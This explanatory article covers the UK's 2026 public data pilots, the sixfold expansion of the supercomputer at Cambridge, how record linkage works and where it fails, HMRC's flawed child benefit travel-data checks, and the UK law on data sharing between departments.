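# The UK government's 2026 public data pilots and the sixfold supercomputer expansion at Cambridge

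## What the government announced in January 2026

Public bodies in the UK hold records on most households, but each keeps its own. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, has people's earnings. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has their benefit claims, and information about energy use is kept elsewhere. Joining up public sector data means connecting records like these so that one public body can use what another has collected. On 26 January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the UK's technology ministry, announced five pilot projects to test new uses of public sector data, some of them with artificial intelligence (AI). It also promised to increase public supercomputing capacity at the University of Cambridge sixfold by the spring.

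The UK government announced the plans in a press release, *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance*, published on 26 January 2026. Ian Murray, then Minister for Digital Government and Data, described them as "a common-sense approach to public sector data". Some listings wrongly date the release to October 2026. On 19 October, staff of GOV.UK, the government's website, updated the page and labelled it as the work of Keir Starmer's government of 2024 to 2026.

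### The five kickstarter projects

DSIT called the pilots "kickstarter" projects. The Government Digital Service (GDS) launched them with the public bodies that hold the data.

- Energy bill support: officials would connect data from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), DWP and HMRC, to see whether this makes it easier to find the households that need help with their bills.
- Health paperwork: the project team would look at whether closer links between public services could spare disabled people and people with long-term health conditions from giving the same information over and over.
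- Adult social care data: GDS would work with the health department on Get Adult Social Care Data, a platform to gather care data and present it clearly to researchers, councils, care providers and the NHS.
- Legal data: the team would explore how to make the National Archives' legal data "AI-ready", meaning fit for AI systems to use reliably, so that small firms could get affordable legal guidance.
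- Weather data: researchers would test how to convert Met Office data into formats that suit AI tools, so that a council could plan its road gritting or a café its stock.

The energy project best fits the description "joined up", because it needs facts about the same household from three places. The legal and weather projects mostly concern the format of information that a single body already holds. They are also the two projects with an obvious use for AI.

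The government launched only the testing on 26 January. Households could not apply for anything new that day, and the government announced no new legal power to share data. It described the benefits as possibilities, saying the projects "could deliver better targeted energy bill help" and people "could receive the help they are entitled to without lengthy admin".

On the same day, the government published a second, more careful account, *National Data Library* (2026). The press release says the social care project is meant to "deliver" a service that "will gather, analyse and share essential data". *National Data Library* says the project "will test whether" bringing the data together could help, with benefits to follow only "if this proves workable". On the energy project, the press release says three departments will bring their data together so that those who need support most get it,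 while the second document says the project "will explore whether" connecting the data would make those people easier to identify. The more careful account is the better guide to what the government had committed to. Neither document gives a budget, an end date or a measure of success for any of the five projects, so they offered little basis for judging later whether the projects had succeeded.

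The companion document includes figures on the size of the problems. Over one in ten households need support to pay their energy bills. People with long-term conditions and disabilities spend the equivalent of nine working days a year on health-related admin. Smaller businesses lose £13.6 billion a year by failing to deal with legal problems, and more than one in five businesses said they lost money to storms and severe weather in 2024. The government did not estimate how much a project might reduce any of these problems, so the £13.6 billion is not an estimate of what the legal data project would save.

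### The National Data Library

All five projects belong to the National Data Library (NDL), the government's programme to make public sector data easier to find, share and use. It featured in the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. According to *Government plans to maximise public sector data* (2026), by the trade body techUK, the NDL was meant to open up public data for AI research and development, starting by identifying five high-impact datasets. In January 2026 the government added better public services and economic growth to the NDL's purposes, and launched five projects rather than five datasets. It allocated over £100 million to the programme, out of £1.9 billion for DSIT's digital priorities over the spending review period.

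By October 2026 ministers were describing the NDL as a remake of the government's open data portal, not the single large store of data its name suggests. The portal mostly links to datasets that other organisations publish, and anyone can download most of them immediately. That works well enough for weather records, but nobody could put a family's tax and benefit records there, so the energy project needs something quite different from a portal.

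The UK government listed several schemes that were already joining up data before the kickstarter projects. The National Underground Asset Register gives people who dig up roads secure access to data from over 600 owners of pipes, cables and the like. Better Outcomes through Linked Data connects records from the justice, health, housing and education departments and from police forces. The kickstarters were meant to add tests of new ways around the obstacles to data access. On the same day, the government also published guidelines on making datasets ready for AI and opened a survey asking businesses and researchers which public data they wanted. People could use the guidelines and the survey straight away, but the projects' benefits were not yet available.

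### The sixfold promise for Cambridge

The supercomputing part of the announcement had separate funding and a separate programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives UK researchers and smaller firms free time on AI supercomputers. These machines have very large numbers of processors for work such as training AI models. DSIT put a further £16 million into the AIRR's capacity at Cambridge. Together with a new National Compute Resource funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, this would "boost the compute capacity at Cambridge sixfold by Spring of this year".

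The sixfold increase applied only to Cambridge, but in the line under its press release's headline, DSIT wrote just that "supercomputing capacity" would increase sixfold, which readers could mistake for a national figure. The companion document published the same day also covers Isambard-AI, which is another public AI supercomputer, and the next national supercomputer, for which the government had set aside £750 million. The sixfold promise applied to neither. DSIT also gave no starting figure or unit, so readers can't tell from the press release alone which measure of capacity would increase sixfold.

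The supercomputer and the data projects were only loosely connected. Of the five projects, only the weather project's description mentions computing time, listing a "compute allocation" alongside Met Office data and AI tools. Connecting tax and benefit records is a different kind of task, and the announcement did not make the energy project dependent on the Cambridge expansion.

### The Creative Content Exchange

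The press release also covered a pilot of the Creative Content Exchange, an online marketplace where museums, archives and other owners of digitised cultural works could license them to buyers, including AI developers. Twelve institutions signed up, among them the Natural History Museum, the National Archives and the V&A, and the UK government aimed to have an operational pilot platform by summer 2026. Ruth Hannant, a senior culture official, had told a House of Lords committee on 13 January that the pilot was "a research undertaking" into whether these collections have commercial value and whether owners and buyers can agree on a fair exchange, according to Pinsent Masons' *How the Creative Content Exchange plays into UK AI policy* (2026). The Natural History Museum, which hosts the pilot team, chose a small firm, Harbr Group, to supply the platform for £500,000 before tax, according to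 the museum's contract notice, *Creative Content Exchange Platform* (2026). A test version followed, and SXSW London's *Creative Content Exchange* advertised a live demonstration. But on 23 July, the funder's page, UKRI's *Creative Content Exchange*, still described the platform as "being developed". UKRI's call for early adopters, *R&D MAP Creative Content Exchange pilot*, offers organisations up to £125,000 each to get their content onto the platform by 30 April 2027, and has the pilot running until mid-2027. The Natural History Museum's *Agreement for Participation in the Creative Content Exchange Project* (2026) limits access to organisations that the museum approves and lets each owner set its own licence terms. The pilot appears to be a closed trial that is taking longer than planned.

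### Who is responsible now

Andy Burnham scrapped DSIT, the department that made these promises, on 20 July 2026, the day he succeeded Starmer as prime minister, as Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) reported. Two days later, the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* set out where DSIT's work would go. GDS went to an enlarged culture department, now the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). AI strategy and public sector AI adoption went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Science went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

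The NDL moved with GDS. Its panel of outside advisers finished work in September 2026, and the programme now falls under the Government Chief Data Officer, Aimee Smith, according to the UK government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026). Her post is in the half of GDS that deals with digital transformation, according to the organisation chart in DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026); the other half runs products such as GOV.UK and the One Login sign-in service. Stephanie Peacock of DCMS is the minister who answers for the NDL in Parliament, and she replied to a question about its datasets on 19 October in UK Parliament's *Research* (2026).

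Murray, whose name was on the January announcement, is also at DCMS, but in a different job. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee that oversees the department, wrote to Murray on 13 October as Minister for Creative Industries, Media and Online Safety. She asked which minister and department now lead on AI and copyright. That question bears directly on the Creative Content Exchange and still had no clear answer nearly three months after the reorganisation.

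The fact sheet does not mention the AIRR by name, but the supercomputing programme moved with science to a different department, BIST, which Jonathan Reynolds leads, as the British Society for Immunology told its members. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, works from the Cabinet Office, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. So three departments are now responsible for plans that one department announced in a single press release. The handover was also slow. In September, more than seven weeks after the break-up, the government told a parliamentary committee that it had not settled where some of DSIT's former functions would go, as MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reported.

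The reshuffle matters less than it might seem, because GDS never controlled most of the data. In a July 2026 letter, the UK government said that departments set their own digital objectives and investments, while GDS sets the overall direction, tries to remove obstacles they share and reviews progress with them every six months. This arrangement has not changed with the move from DSIT to DCMS. For the energy project, HMRC, DWP and DESNZ therefore still keep separate records for their own purposes, and someone has to work out which entries in the three sets describe the same household.

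## Matching records held by different departments

"Joining up data" can mean at least four different things, which differ widely in how much one public body learns from another. The energy project, for example, needs both DWP's benefit records and HMRC's earnings records.

| What the two bodies could do | Who learns what |
|---|---|
| Send a copy: HMRC gives DWP a file of earnings | DWP sees every field for everyone in the file, including people it has no reason to look up |
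| Answer a yes-or-no query: DWP asks whether one person earned less than a set amount | DWP learns one fact, and HMRC learns that DWP is dealing with that person |
| Link records: a team works out which entries in the two files belong to the same person and combines them | The team sees names and addresses, and whoever uses the result sees earnings and benefits side by side |
| Build a shared database: both bodies keep their records in one system | Staff of both bodies see whatever their access rights allow, for as long as the system runs |

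A query reveals the least, though DWP could still work out someone's earnings by asking about several amounts in turn. Linking records doesn't have to reveal much either. According to *GUILD*, a set of guidance on linking datasets, data linkers commonly keep names and birth dates apart from the rest of the record, so neither the person matching the records nor the researcher studying them sees both names and earnings. This works for research, but an official or a supplier eventually needs to know whose energy bill to reduce.

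The UK government described the energy project with the phrases "bringing this information together" and "securely connecting" it, which could mean any of the four approaches. All four require someone to match records. Even to answer a yes-or-no query, HMRC has to find the right person first.

### How record linkage works

Record linkage means deciding which records in different datasets refer to the same person, household or address. Analysts first clean the data by putting names in the same case, stripping the spaces from postcodes and writing all dates in the same format. They also look for placeholders that could be mistaken for real values. A clerk who doesn't know someone's date of birth may enter 1 January, so two people recorded with that date may not share a birthday. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015) treated the NHS number 1234567890 as invalid when they tested the linkage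 of England's hospital records in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*.

Next, the analysts choose which identifiers to compare. The National Insurance number is the obvious choice for earnings and benefits, because HMRC and DWP both use it. Schools and hospitals use their own numbers, so analysts have to link records across those services by name, sex, date of birth and postcode. An energy meter belongs to a property, so analysts need an address reference such as the Unique Property Reference Number, which identifies a building or flat. They then have to work out who lives there, and the person who claims a benefit may not be the one who pays the energy bill.

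Exact matching usually comes first, because it is quick and anyone can check the rules. The hospital system that Hagger-Johnson and colleagues tested had three rules, all of which required the same sex and date of birth. Two records then counted as the same patient if they also shared one of the following:

- an NHS number
- a postcode and the hospital's own patient number
- a postcode alone, unless the NHS numbers differed or the postcode was a communal one.

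Strict rules like these can miss a match because of one wrong digit in a birth date. Analysts may then use probabilistic matching, which adds up the evidence for and against a match and doesn't require perfect agreement. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026) simulated Germany's plan to count its population from official registers. It used exact matching first, then ran Splink, free linkage software from the UK's Ministry of Justice, on the remaining records.

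### The Fellegi-Sunter method

Splink uses a version of a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. It still generally does best in comparisons, according to *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*. For each field, the analyst needs two probabilities, which Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* defines as follows:

- m is the chance that the field agrees when the two records belong to the same person. Typing errors, house moves and changes of name all lower it, so m is mostly a measure of data quality.
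- u is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. This is a measure of coincidence. Two strangers have about a 50% chance of being the same sex, but only about a 0.01% chance of sharing a date of birth if their ages are spread over 30 years.

A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's score. Each extra point doubles the odds that the two records belong to the same person. A field that differs adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. This second formula appears in the Arizona Department of Health Services' *IWeb Administrator Guide*, a manual for a vaccination register that also has to match records.

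Suppose the surname and postcode have these values:

| Field | m | u | Score if it agrees | Score if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.57 | −4.31 |
| Postcode | 0.90 | 0.001 | +9.81 | −3.32 |

If both fields agree, the total is 6.57 + 9.81 = 16.38, which multiplies the odds of a match by 85,500. If the person has moved house and only the surname agrees, the total is 6.57 − 3.32 = 3.25, which multiplies the odds by only about 9.5.

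Whether 16.38 is enough depends on how many candidates there are. If two files list the same million people, each record in the first has one true match among a million in the second, which gives a starting score of −19.93. Adding 16.38 brings it to −3.55, a probability of only about 8%. The probability is low because, with these values of u, about ten strangers in the second file would share both the surname and the postcode by chance. With Splink's figures of 0.98 for m and 0.0001 for u, a matching birth date adds 13.26 points and raises the probability to 99.9%. The person who has moved gets the same 13.26 points but ends up at only about 9%. They would need a matching forename, or better a National Insurance number, to have a good chance of being found.

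One weakness of the method is that it treats the fields as independent, which they aren't within a family. Two brothers share a surname and a postcode largely because they belong to the same family, so the score counts one piece of evidence twice. Twins share a birth date as well.

The software can also count similar values as a partial match. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* scored the similarity of names from 0 to 1 and set thresholds at 0.9 and 0.7. By that measure "Smith" and "Smyth" score 0.89, so they would fall between the two thresholds.

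Finally, someone has to choose a cut-off score above which two records count as a match. A high cut-off produces fewer false matches, where the records of two people are joined, but more missed matches, where one person's records stay apart. A low one does the reverse. Staff can check the doubtful pairs by hand, but this gets expensive with millions of records.

### How often UK linkage goes wrong, and for whom

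To measure linkage errors, researchers need a dataset where they already know which records belong to the same person. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues used a national register of children in intensive care, whose staff check patients' identities carefully, and ran the hospital rules on its 166,406 admissions. The rules wrongly joined only 0.2% of the records that belonged to different patients, but missed 4.1% of the true matches. As a result, they understated the rate of readmission to intensive care by 3.8%.

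The odds of at least one missed match were 3.6 times as high for Black children as for white children, and 1.35 times as high for Asian children. The odds of a false match were about four times as high for Black children and about three times as high for Asian children, but these estimates are much less certain because they come from only 82 patients with false matches. The hospital rules are more than a decade old, but the researchers thought errors might be higher in ordinary hospital data because staff record the details less carefully there.

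Other studies have found similar patterns. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* reports that men were matched correctly more often than women, mainly because more women change their surname when they marry. Of the people the software failed to link correctly, 64.7% had completely different surnames in the two datasets. In south-east London, *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome in a data linkage* found that mental health patients from every other recorded ethnic group were less likely to be matched than white patients. *An approach to linking education, social care and electronic health records* gives misspelt names, wrongly recorded birth dates and frequent moves as likely reasons. The reviews cited in *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* also connect missed matches with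 deprivation and health. A project meant to find struggling households will therefore have the most difficulty matching the records of some of the people it most needs to reach.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) set the closest UK precedent for joining tax and benefit records when it linked the 2011 Census to DWP and HMRC data. It first linked 89.7% of census records to a DWP or HMRC identifier, then raised this to 96.7% in a second stage. The remaining 3.3% consisted of 0.8% that ONS could not link to its central index of people and 2.5% that linked to the index but got no tax or benefit identifier.

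The missing 3.3% may include people who were not in the tax and benefit data, and ONS could not separate them from people it had failed to match, so the figure can't be read as an error rate. Similarly, the south London study could not match 17.5% of its young patients to school absence records, partly because some went to independent schools, which don't appear in those records. A high match rate is also weak evidence of accuracy, because false matches raise it.

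*Measuring error in the Demographic Index* (Archer, Diyasena and Grant) separates three kinds of error in the ONS index, which groups people's health, education and tax records under one ID. Clustering error means that records are grouped wrongly, coverage error means that the index has too many or too few people, and measurement error means that the data themselves are wrong. *Linking of the 2021 Census to massive linked administrative data* (Plachta and Collyer, 2023) compared a sample of the index with the census and found that the index had split 2.3% of people across several IDs and merged 0.3% with other people. It also found that 29.5% of the index's records had no counterpart in the census, so coverage was a far bigger problem than matching. A list of people who used public services at some point over many years will include many who have since died or moved abroad, and better matching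 will not remove them.

### HMRC's child benefit checks

In 2025 HMRC used linked data to decide whose payments to stop, and thousands of families who had done nothing wrong lost their child benefit for a time. HMRC pays the benefit to around 6.9 million families. Parents are supposed to report moving abroad, but some don't, and HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. HMRC therefore asked for help from the Home Office, which receives passenger details from airlines. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how the scheme worked.

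For a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the names, National Insurance numbers, birth dates and home addresses of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office matched them to its flight data and sent back those who seemed to have been out of the UK for 12 weeks or more, about 2% of the sample. Experienced HMRC staff then checked these people against Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, and cleared 527 who appeared to still have a job in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 while it asked them for proof of residence.

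HMRC found that 61% of those 3,656 families were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks, and considered the pilot a success. On these figures, though, 1,411 eligible families had their payments suspended before the wider rollout began.

The rollout started in August 2025. HMRC had expected to use experienced compliance staff, but they weren't available in time, so it brought in temporary staff. It judged the PAYE check too difficult for them to do at the start, so it moved the check to the end of the process. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one, which nobody had planned and HMRC noticed only later. Claimants who had flown to other European countries, probably the majority, got a 14-page form with more than 70 questions. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

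#### What was wrong with the data

Even a perfect match between the two datasets would not have shown where these people lived. The Home Office had told HMRC that the travel data could only be a starting point for enquiries. The data was mostly details that passengers give before they travel, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reported on a family who had booked a trip to Portugal in 2023 but stayed at home because of a serious illness, and who received HMRC's letter two years later.

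The rollout also used only flight data, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have returned. The same happened to people in Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border. These are not linkage errors, because the travel record would have been incomplete even if the Home Office had matched it to the right person.

Linkage errors probably contributed too. The National Audit Office lists "incorrect or misattributed travel records" among the problems, but doesn't say how many there were. A missed match can do as much harm here as a false one. If the software links someone's outward flight but not their flight home, perhaps because the airline spelled the name differently, that person appears to have left for good. In The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*,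 a father described a five-day holiday in Vienna, with flights in and out of Heathrow, after which HMRC had no record of his return. Either a missed match or a missing record could explain this, and the family would have had no way to tell which.

Because the search had been extended to five years, HMRC questioned some parents about absences from before their child was born. In these cases, the travel data could be accurate and correctly matched but still irrelevant to the claim.

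#### How many families HMRC wrongly suspended

John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, gave the latest count in a letter to the Commons Treasury Committee on 2 September 2026. The UK government figures run to 27 July. By then HMRC had confirmed around 14,400 of the 23,800 claimants (three in five) as eligible and found about 9,300 ineligible. Around 100 cases were still open. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants (90%) were eligible.

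Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* gives a higher number from January 2026. HMRC then found mistakes in how it had recorded the outcomes, and by March it had cut the number of eligible claimants to 13,700, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The number has risen slightly since, partly because some claimants challenged HMRC's decision and won. HMRC cleared most eligible families first, so the share of closed cases that were ineligible rose from 8% in December to 41% by February.

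Even the July figures are uncertain in both directions. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some ineligible claimants probably passed the check. It also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been eligible.

HMRC's decision to move the PAYE check clearly made things worse, but the missing check, which most coverage blamed, can't account for most of the harm. The simpler version that HMRC brought back in the autumn cleared 5,327 claimants. By April 2026 another 8,829 had shown in other ways that they were eligible, so the simpler check would have missed them even at the start. They lost their money because HMRC suspended payments before asking them about their eligibility.

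#### What HMRC changed

HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October 2025. It apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and backdated the payments it restored. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

The checks restarted in March 2026, at 50 new cases a week. HMRC now writes to claimants first and suspends payments only if they don't answer within a month. It again checks PAYE records at the start, and the travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland and children born after the absence. It asks for two pieces of evidence, down from four. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new cases and closed about 650, and almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. That share is better than the 39% in the first rollout, but it could change substantially as the slower cases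 finish.

Oversight was also a problem. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing under the Digital Economy Act, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with the matches afterwards. HMRC didn't tell the board about its planned changes, and wasn't required to. The board has since introduced an annual check in which departments must declare such changes.

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected for the year. Marks told the committee that the long-term savings would also fall short of the £350 million forecast in 2024. To make up some of the shortfall, HMRC is working with the Home Office on plans to search a longer period of travel again, this time with a safeguard to exclude absences from before the family's claim began.

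## When departments may share personal data

The approval that HMRC had for its child benefit checks answered only one of the questions people run together when they ask whether the government is "allowed" to share data. They could be asking:

- whether the body that holds the data has a legal power to disclose it
- whether the planned use complies with data protection law
- whether the public accepts it.

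A scheme can be lawful and unpopular, or popular and unlawful.

### Legal gateways

A legal gateway is a provision that lets one public body disclose data to another for a stated purpose. The main gateways are in Part 5 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017*. Section 35 lets a "specified person", usually a public body listed in the Act, disclose information to another specified person for a "specified objective", which ministers set in regulations.

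According to the government's *Code of Practice for public authorities disclosing information*, last updated in 2020, any objective ministers choose must do three things: improve a public service or help provide a benefit, improve the well-being of individuals or households, and support the work of a body on the list. The original objectives included helping people with several disadvantages at once, helping people in fuel poverty and, more narrowly, finding vulnerable people who needed help retuning their televisions in 2018 and 2019.

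The code gives the example of a council that wants police and school records to find families who qualify for a support programme. The council checks that its aim fits an existing objective and that the police and the school are on the list. If either check fails, ministers can add an objective or a body through new regulations. Even if both checks pass, the police and the school can refuse, because the Act permits sharing but doesn't require it.

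Debt and fraud have their own gateways, with separate lists of bodies, and other gateways let departments exchange information with energy and water companies. Health and adult social care bodies in England are on none of these lists. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, confirms in its guidance *Data sharing across the public sector* that the Act does not currently cover health and social care. The kickstarter projects on health paperwork and adult social care would therefore need another legal route to any personal data from those bodies.

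A body that receives data through a gateway can normally use it only for the original purpose. There are exceptions, such as preventing crime or protecting a vulnerable adult, but they don't apply to HMRC's data unless HMRC consents. HMRC has its own duty of confidentiality under a 2005 Act, and its staff commit a crime if they unlawfully disclose information that identifies a taxpayer. The 2017 Act extends those penalties to people who receive HMRC's data through a gateway and unlawfully pass it on. In the energy project, HMRC therefore keeps control over its earnings data even after another department has a copy.

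### Data protection law after the 2025 Act

Even when a gateway applies, the 2017 Act prohibits any disclosure that would break data protection law, as the ICO points out. Most of that law is in the UK GDPR, the regulation that the UK kept after leaving the EU. Parliament amended the rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to the government's commencement plans, *Data Use and Access Act 2025*, the main changes took effect on 5 February 2026, ten days after the kickstarter announcement. The dates below come from *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a table of the Act's provisions by the law firm Magrath.

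| Rule | What changed | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | A public body must rely on its own public task, not another body's | 5 February 2026 |
| Purpose limitation | Some kinds of reuse automatically count as compatible with the original purpose | 5 February 2026 |
| Automated decisions | A computer can make most significant decisions alone, with safeguards | 5 February 2026 |
| Complaints | Organisations must have a process for data protection complaints | 19 June 2026 |
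| Regulator | An Information Commission takes over from the Information Commissioner | Not in force by mid-2026 |

Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis, a justification from a short list that includes consent and contract. Departments often rely on "public task", meaning that they need the data for official work in the public interest. The explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* say that the task must be the body's own. HMRC can't justify giving DWP someone's earnings data solely on the grounds that DWP's task is to pay benefits. The Act also created a new basis, "recognised legitimate interests", but public authorities can't use it for their official tasks.

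Purpose limitation bars an organisation from reusing personal data in a way that is incompatible with the reason it collected them. Officials normally have to consider how closely the two purposes are connected and how the new use would affect the person. They can skip this test if the person gives new consent, or if the use is for research or statistics with the required safeguards. They can also skip it if a law authorises the use and the use is necessary to protect certain public interests, including taxation and social security. A gateway can therefore help a department meet the purpose limitation rule as well as give it the power to disclose.

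The rules on automated decisions changed the most. The UK GDPR used to ban organisations from making significant decisions about people solely by computer, with some exceptions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO as saying the law has moved to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Under the new Article 22C in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation must tell people about such a decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

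Stricter limits remain for health data and other sensitive categories. A significant decision using such data can be fully automated only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and a contract or law provides for the decision. Disability benefit records reveal health information, so this limit would matter for many support schemes.

The safeguards apply only when no human was "meaningfully" involved in the decision. The Act doesn't say how much involvement is enough, though ministers can define it in regulations. The ICO published its interpretation for consultation in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In June, its *One year on* (2026) said the regulator was only starting work on a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The safeguards alone also don't make a department wait for an answer before it stops a payment.

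### One record, three uses

Suppose an HMRC record shows that a woman earned £14,000 last year.

Suppose a department wants to give a woman a discount on her energy bill. The fuel poverty objective allows it to obtain her data if it is on the list of permitted bodies. The department only needs to know whether she earned less than the limit, not that she earned £14,000, so HMRC should answer yes or no. If a computer refuses her the discount without any human involvement, she can probably challenge the decision under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, though the department might argue that losing a small discount isn't significant enough for the article to apply.

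Later, the department wants to check whether she is claiming a benefit fraudulently. It still has HMRC's answer from the discount scheme but can't reuse it without HMRC's consent. If the answer had come from a council, the exception for preventing crime might have allowed the reuse. HMRC could instead make a new disclosure through the fraud gateway, if the department is on that list too. Purpose limitation is unlikely to prevent this, because protecting the social security system is one of the public interests that can justify reuse. But stopping her benefit would clearly be a significant decision, so the safeguards would apply if a computer made it alone.

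Finally, someone wants to use her record and millions of others to train a model that predicts which households will fall behind on their bills. If a department plans to use the model to find people who need help, the training might fit the fuel poverty objective, but the department would have to explain why it needs identifiable records of so many people who will never receive help. A company building a commercial product would struggle to find an objective that fits. The 2017 Act also has a gateway for research, and the government's *Digital Economy Act 2017 part 5 codes of practice* includes accreditation criteria for it.

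Data protection law is now less strict about this last use. Its new definition of scientific research includes commercial work that can reasonably be described as scientific. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells, in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, think the changes give organisations "significantly more latitude" to reuse personal data for AI training. However, this mostly helps organisations that already hold the data. The 2025 Act doesn't give HMRC a power to hand over the woman's record, so it may do more for a company with its own customer database than for one that hopes to train on tax records.

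### What the public accepts

DSIT commissioned Ipsos, a polling company, to find out what people thought of the NDL. Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026) covers ten online focus groups and ten in-depth interviews held in February and March 2025. The government published it in April 2026, after launching the kickstarters. Research like this can show how people think about a subject but not how many hold each view.

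Focus group participants generally assumed the government already shared data on a large scale, and were surprised to hear how little it shares. Some were disappointed, because they could see the benefit of not having to repeat their medical history, and others didn't believe it. Participants were much more comfortable with public bodies using their data than with companies, which they expected to misuse it for profit.

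The word "library" made participants imagine a single store that anyone could browse, which one of them called "a hacker's dream". They felt better when they heard that the National Data Library would work as a catalogue and that each organisation would keep its own data, but they often slipped back into thinking of it as a central database.

This reassurance doesn't apply well to the energy project, because participants preferred the NDL to offer anonymous or aggregate data and the project has to identify particular households. The groups also met before HMRC's child benefit rollout. One participant suggested flagging benefit claimants who take several holidays a year, which is similar to what HMRC did with travel data that summer. Another had already become more wary of data sharing after losing benefits because HMRC had wrongly recorded them as employed.

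Ipsos cites an earlier poll in which 35% supported sharing between departments "where it will lead to improvements or efficiencies" and 39% opposed it "no matter the benefit". That is a bad result for the government, because even with a benefit on offer, fewer people supported sharing than opposed it outright. The poll doesn't measure support for any specific scheme, though, and people might well answer differently if the question mentioned help with energy bills.

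A more recent survey, Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,279 UK adults in May 2026. It found that 74% had the NHS App or an equivalent, 48% used it regularly and 33% had never looked at their health records. These figures describe how people use the app and their health records, so they're a poor guide to whether people would accept HMRC telling DWP what they earn. But they suggest that many people would not notice a mistake in their records before a department acted on it.

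The government has lost public support for a data scheme before. In 2014 the NHS planned to link hospital and GP records in a programme called care.data and let a wide range of approved organisations buy access. The BMJ reported that privacy campaigners and the ICO criticised the publicity for not making it clear that patients could opt out. *Care.data and access to UK health records*, a history of the programme, found that politicians and managers had pushed ahead without properly consulting anyone. In 2016 the government abandoned care.data, which had legal backing but too little public trust.

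### The argument over wider sharing

Supporters of wider sharing begin with the problems caused by keeping records apart. Durkee, Gaydhani and Richards (2026), in *Connecting data to enable modern digital government*, give the example of young children, whose information often sits in separate systems run by different organisations. Connecting it could help more of them get support before they start school. DARE UK, a programme that develops secure ways to research sensitive data, says that getting access to data and linking it are among researchers' most persistent problems. People in the focus groups readily saw the point of joined-up services, which gives this argument some support.

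Supporters also argue that the current system is hard to use even when the law permits sharing. In its *RSS response to Digital Economy Act 2017 Consultation* (2017), the Royal Statistical Society complained that nobody had clearly established which gateways were available to researchers or what rules applied, and asked for a review. Because the powers are optional, an official who is unsure can always take the safer option and refuse.

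In Computer Weekly's *UK government's National Data Library works up steam*, Nigel Shadbolt, chair of the Open Data Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for better use of data, calls for common standards, regular checks for gaps in the data and clear governance. These measures would make sharing easier and safer, but they don't address objections to the sharing itself. The UK government said it had considered proposals for the National Data Library published by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank.

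In an October 2024 note, the health privacy group medConfidential objected that the public would not distinguish between the NDL and the government's other data projects. If DWP obtained claimants' mental health notes, for example, people would blame the NDL even if DWP had followed the rules.

The NDL doesn't hold any such records, as Lanman and Panayotova confirm in *The National Data Library* (2026), but the government has blurred this distinction itself. It made the energy project part of the NDL programme, and it launched the NDL in June 2026 alongside a project on early years services, as Wray reported in *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*. The focus groups also kept returning to the idea of a central database after hearing that there wouldn't be one. medConfidential was probably right on this point.

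Another objection is that the safeguards are weak. When the 2017 Act was still a bill, the digital rights group Open Rights Group called it a "massive shift in data sharing" with most of the safeguards in codes of "dubious enforceability", in *Digital Economy Act 2017/Bill proceedings*. The code does not create legal obligations of its own. Bodies must "have regard" to it, and those that don't may lose access to the powers. But the limits on reuse and the criminal penalties are in the Act, and data protection law separately requires bodies to share as little as possible. The objection is strongest for safeguards that depend on the code, such as the public register of sharing agreements.

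Ministers have also defended the system. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Government to retain data sharing powers in Digital Economy Act*, the government kept the debt and fraud powers after a review and said that respondents to a consultation had no privacy concerns. It also cited an ICO report that the Act had mechanisms for "robust scrutiny". The consultation is weak evidence, because few people outside government would know to reply to one. The ICO's finding is stronger evidence, but it was about scrutiny of the sharing agreements, and that scrutiny didn't prevent the child benefit errors.

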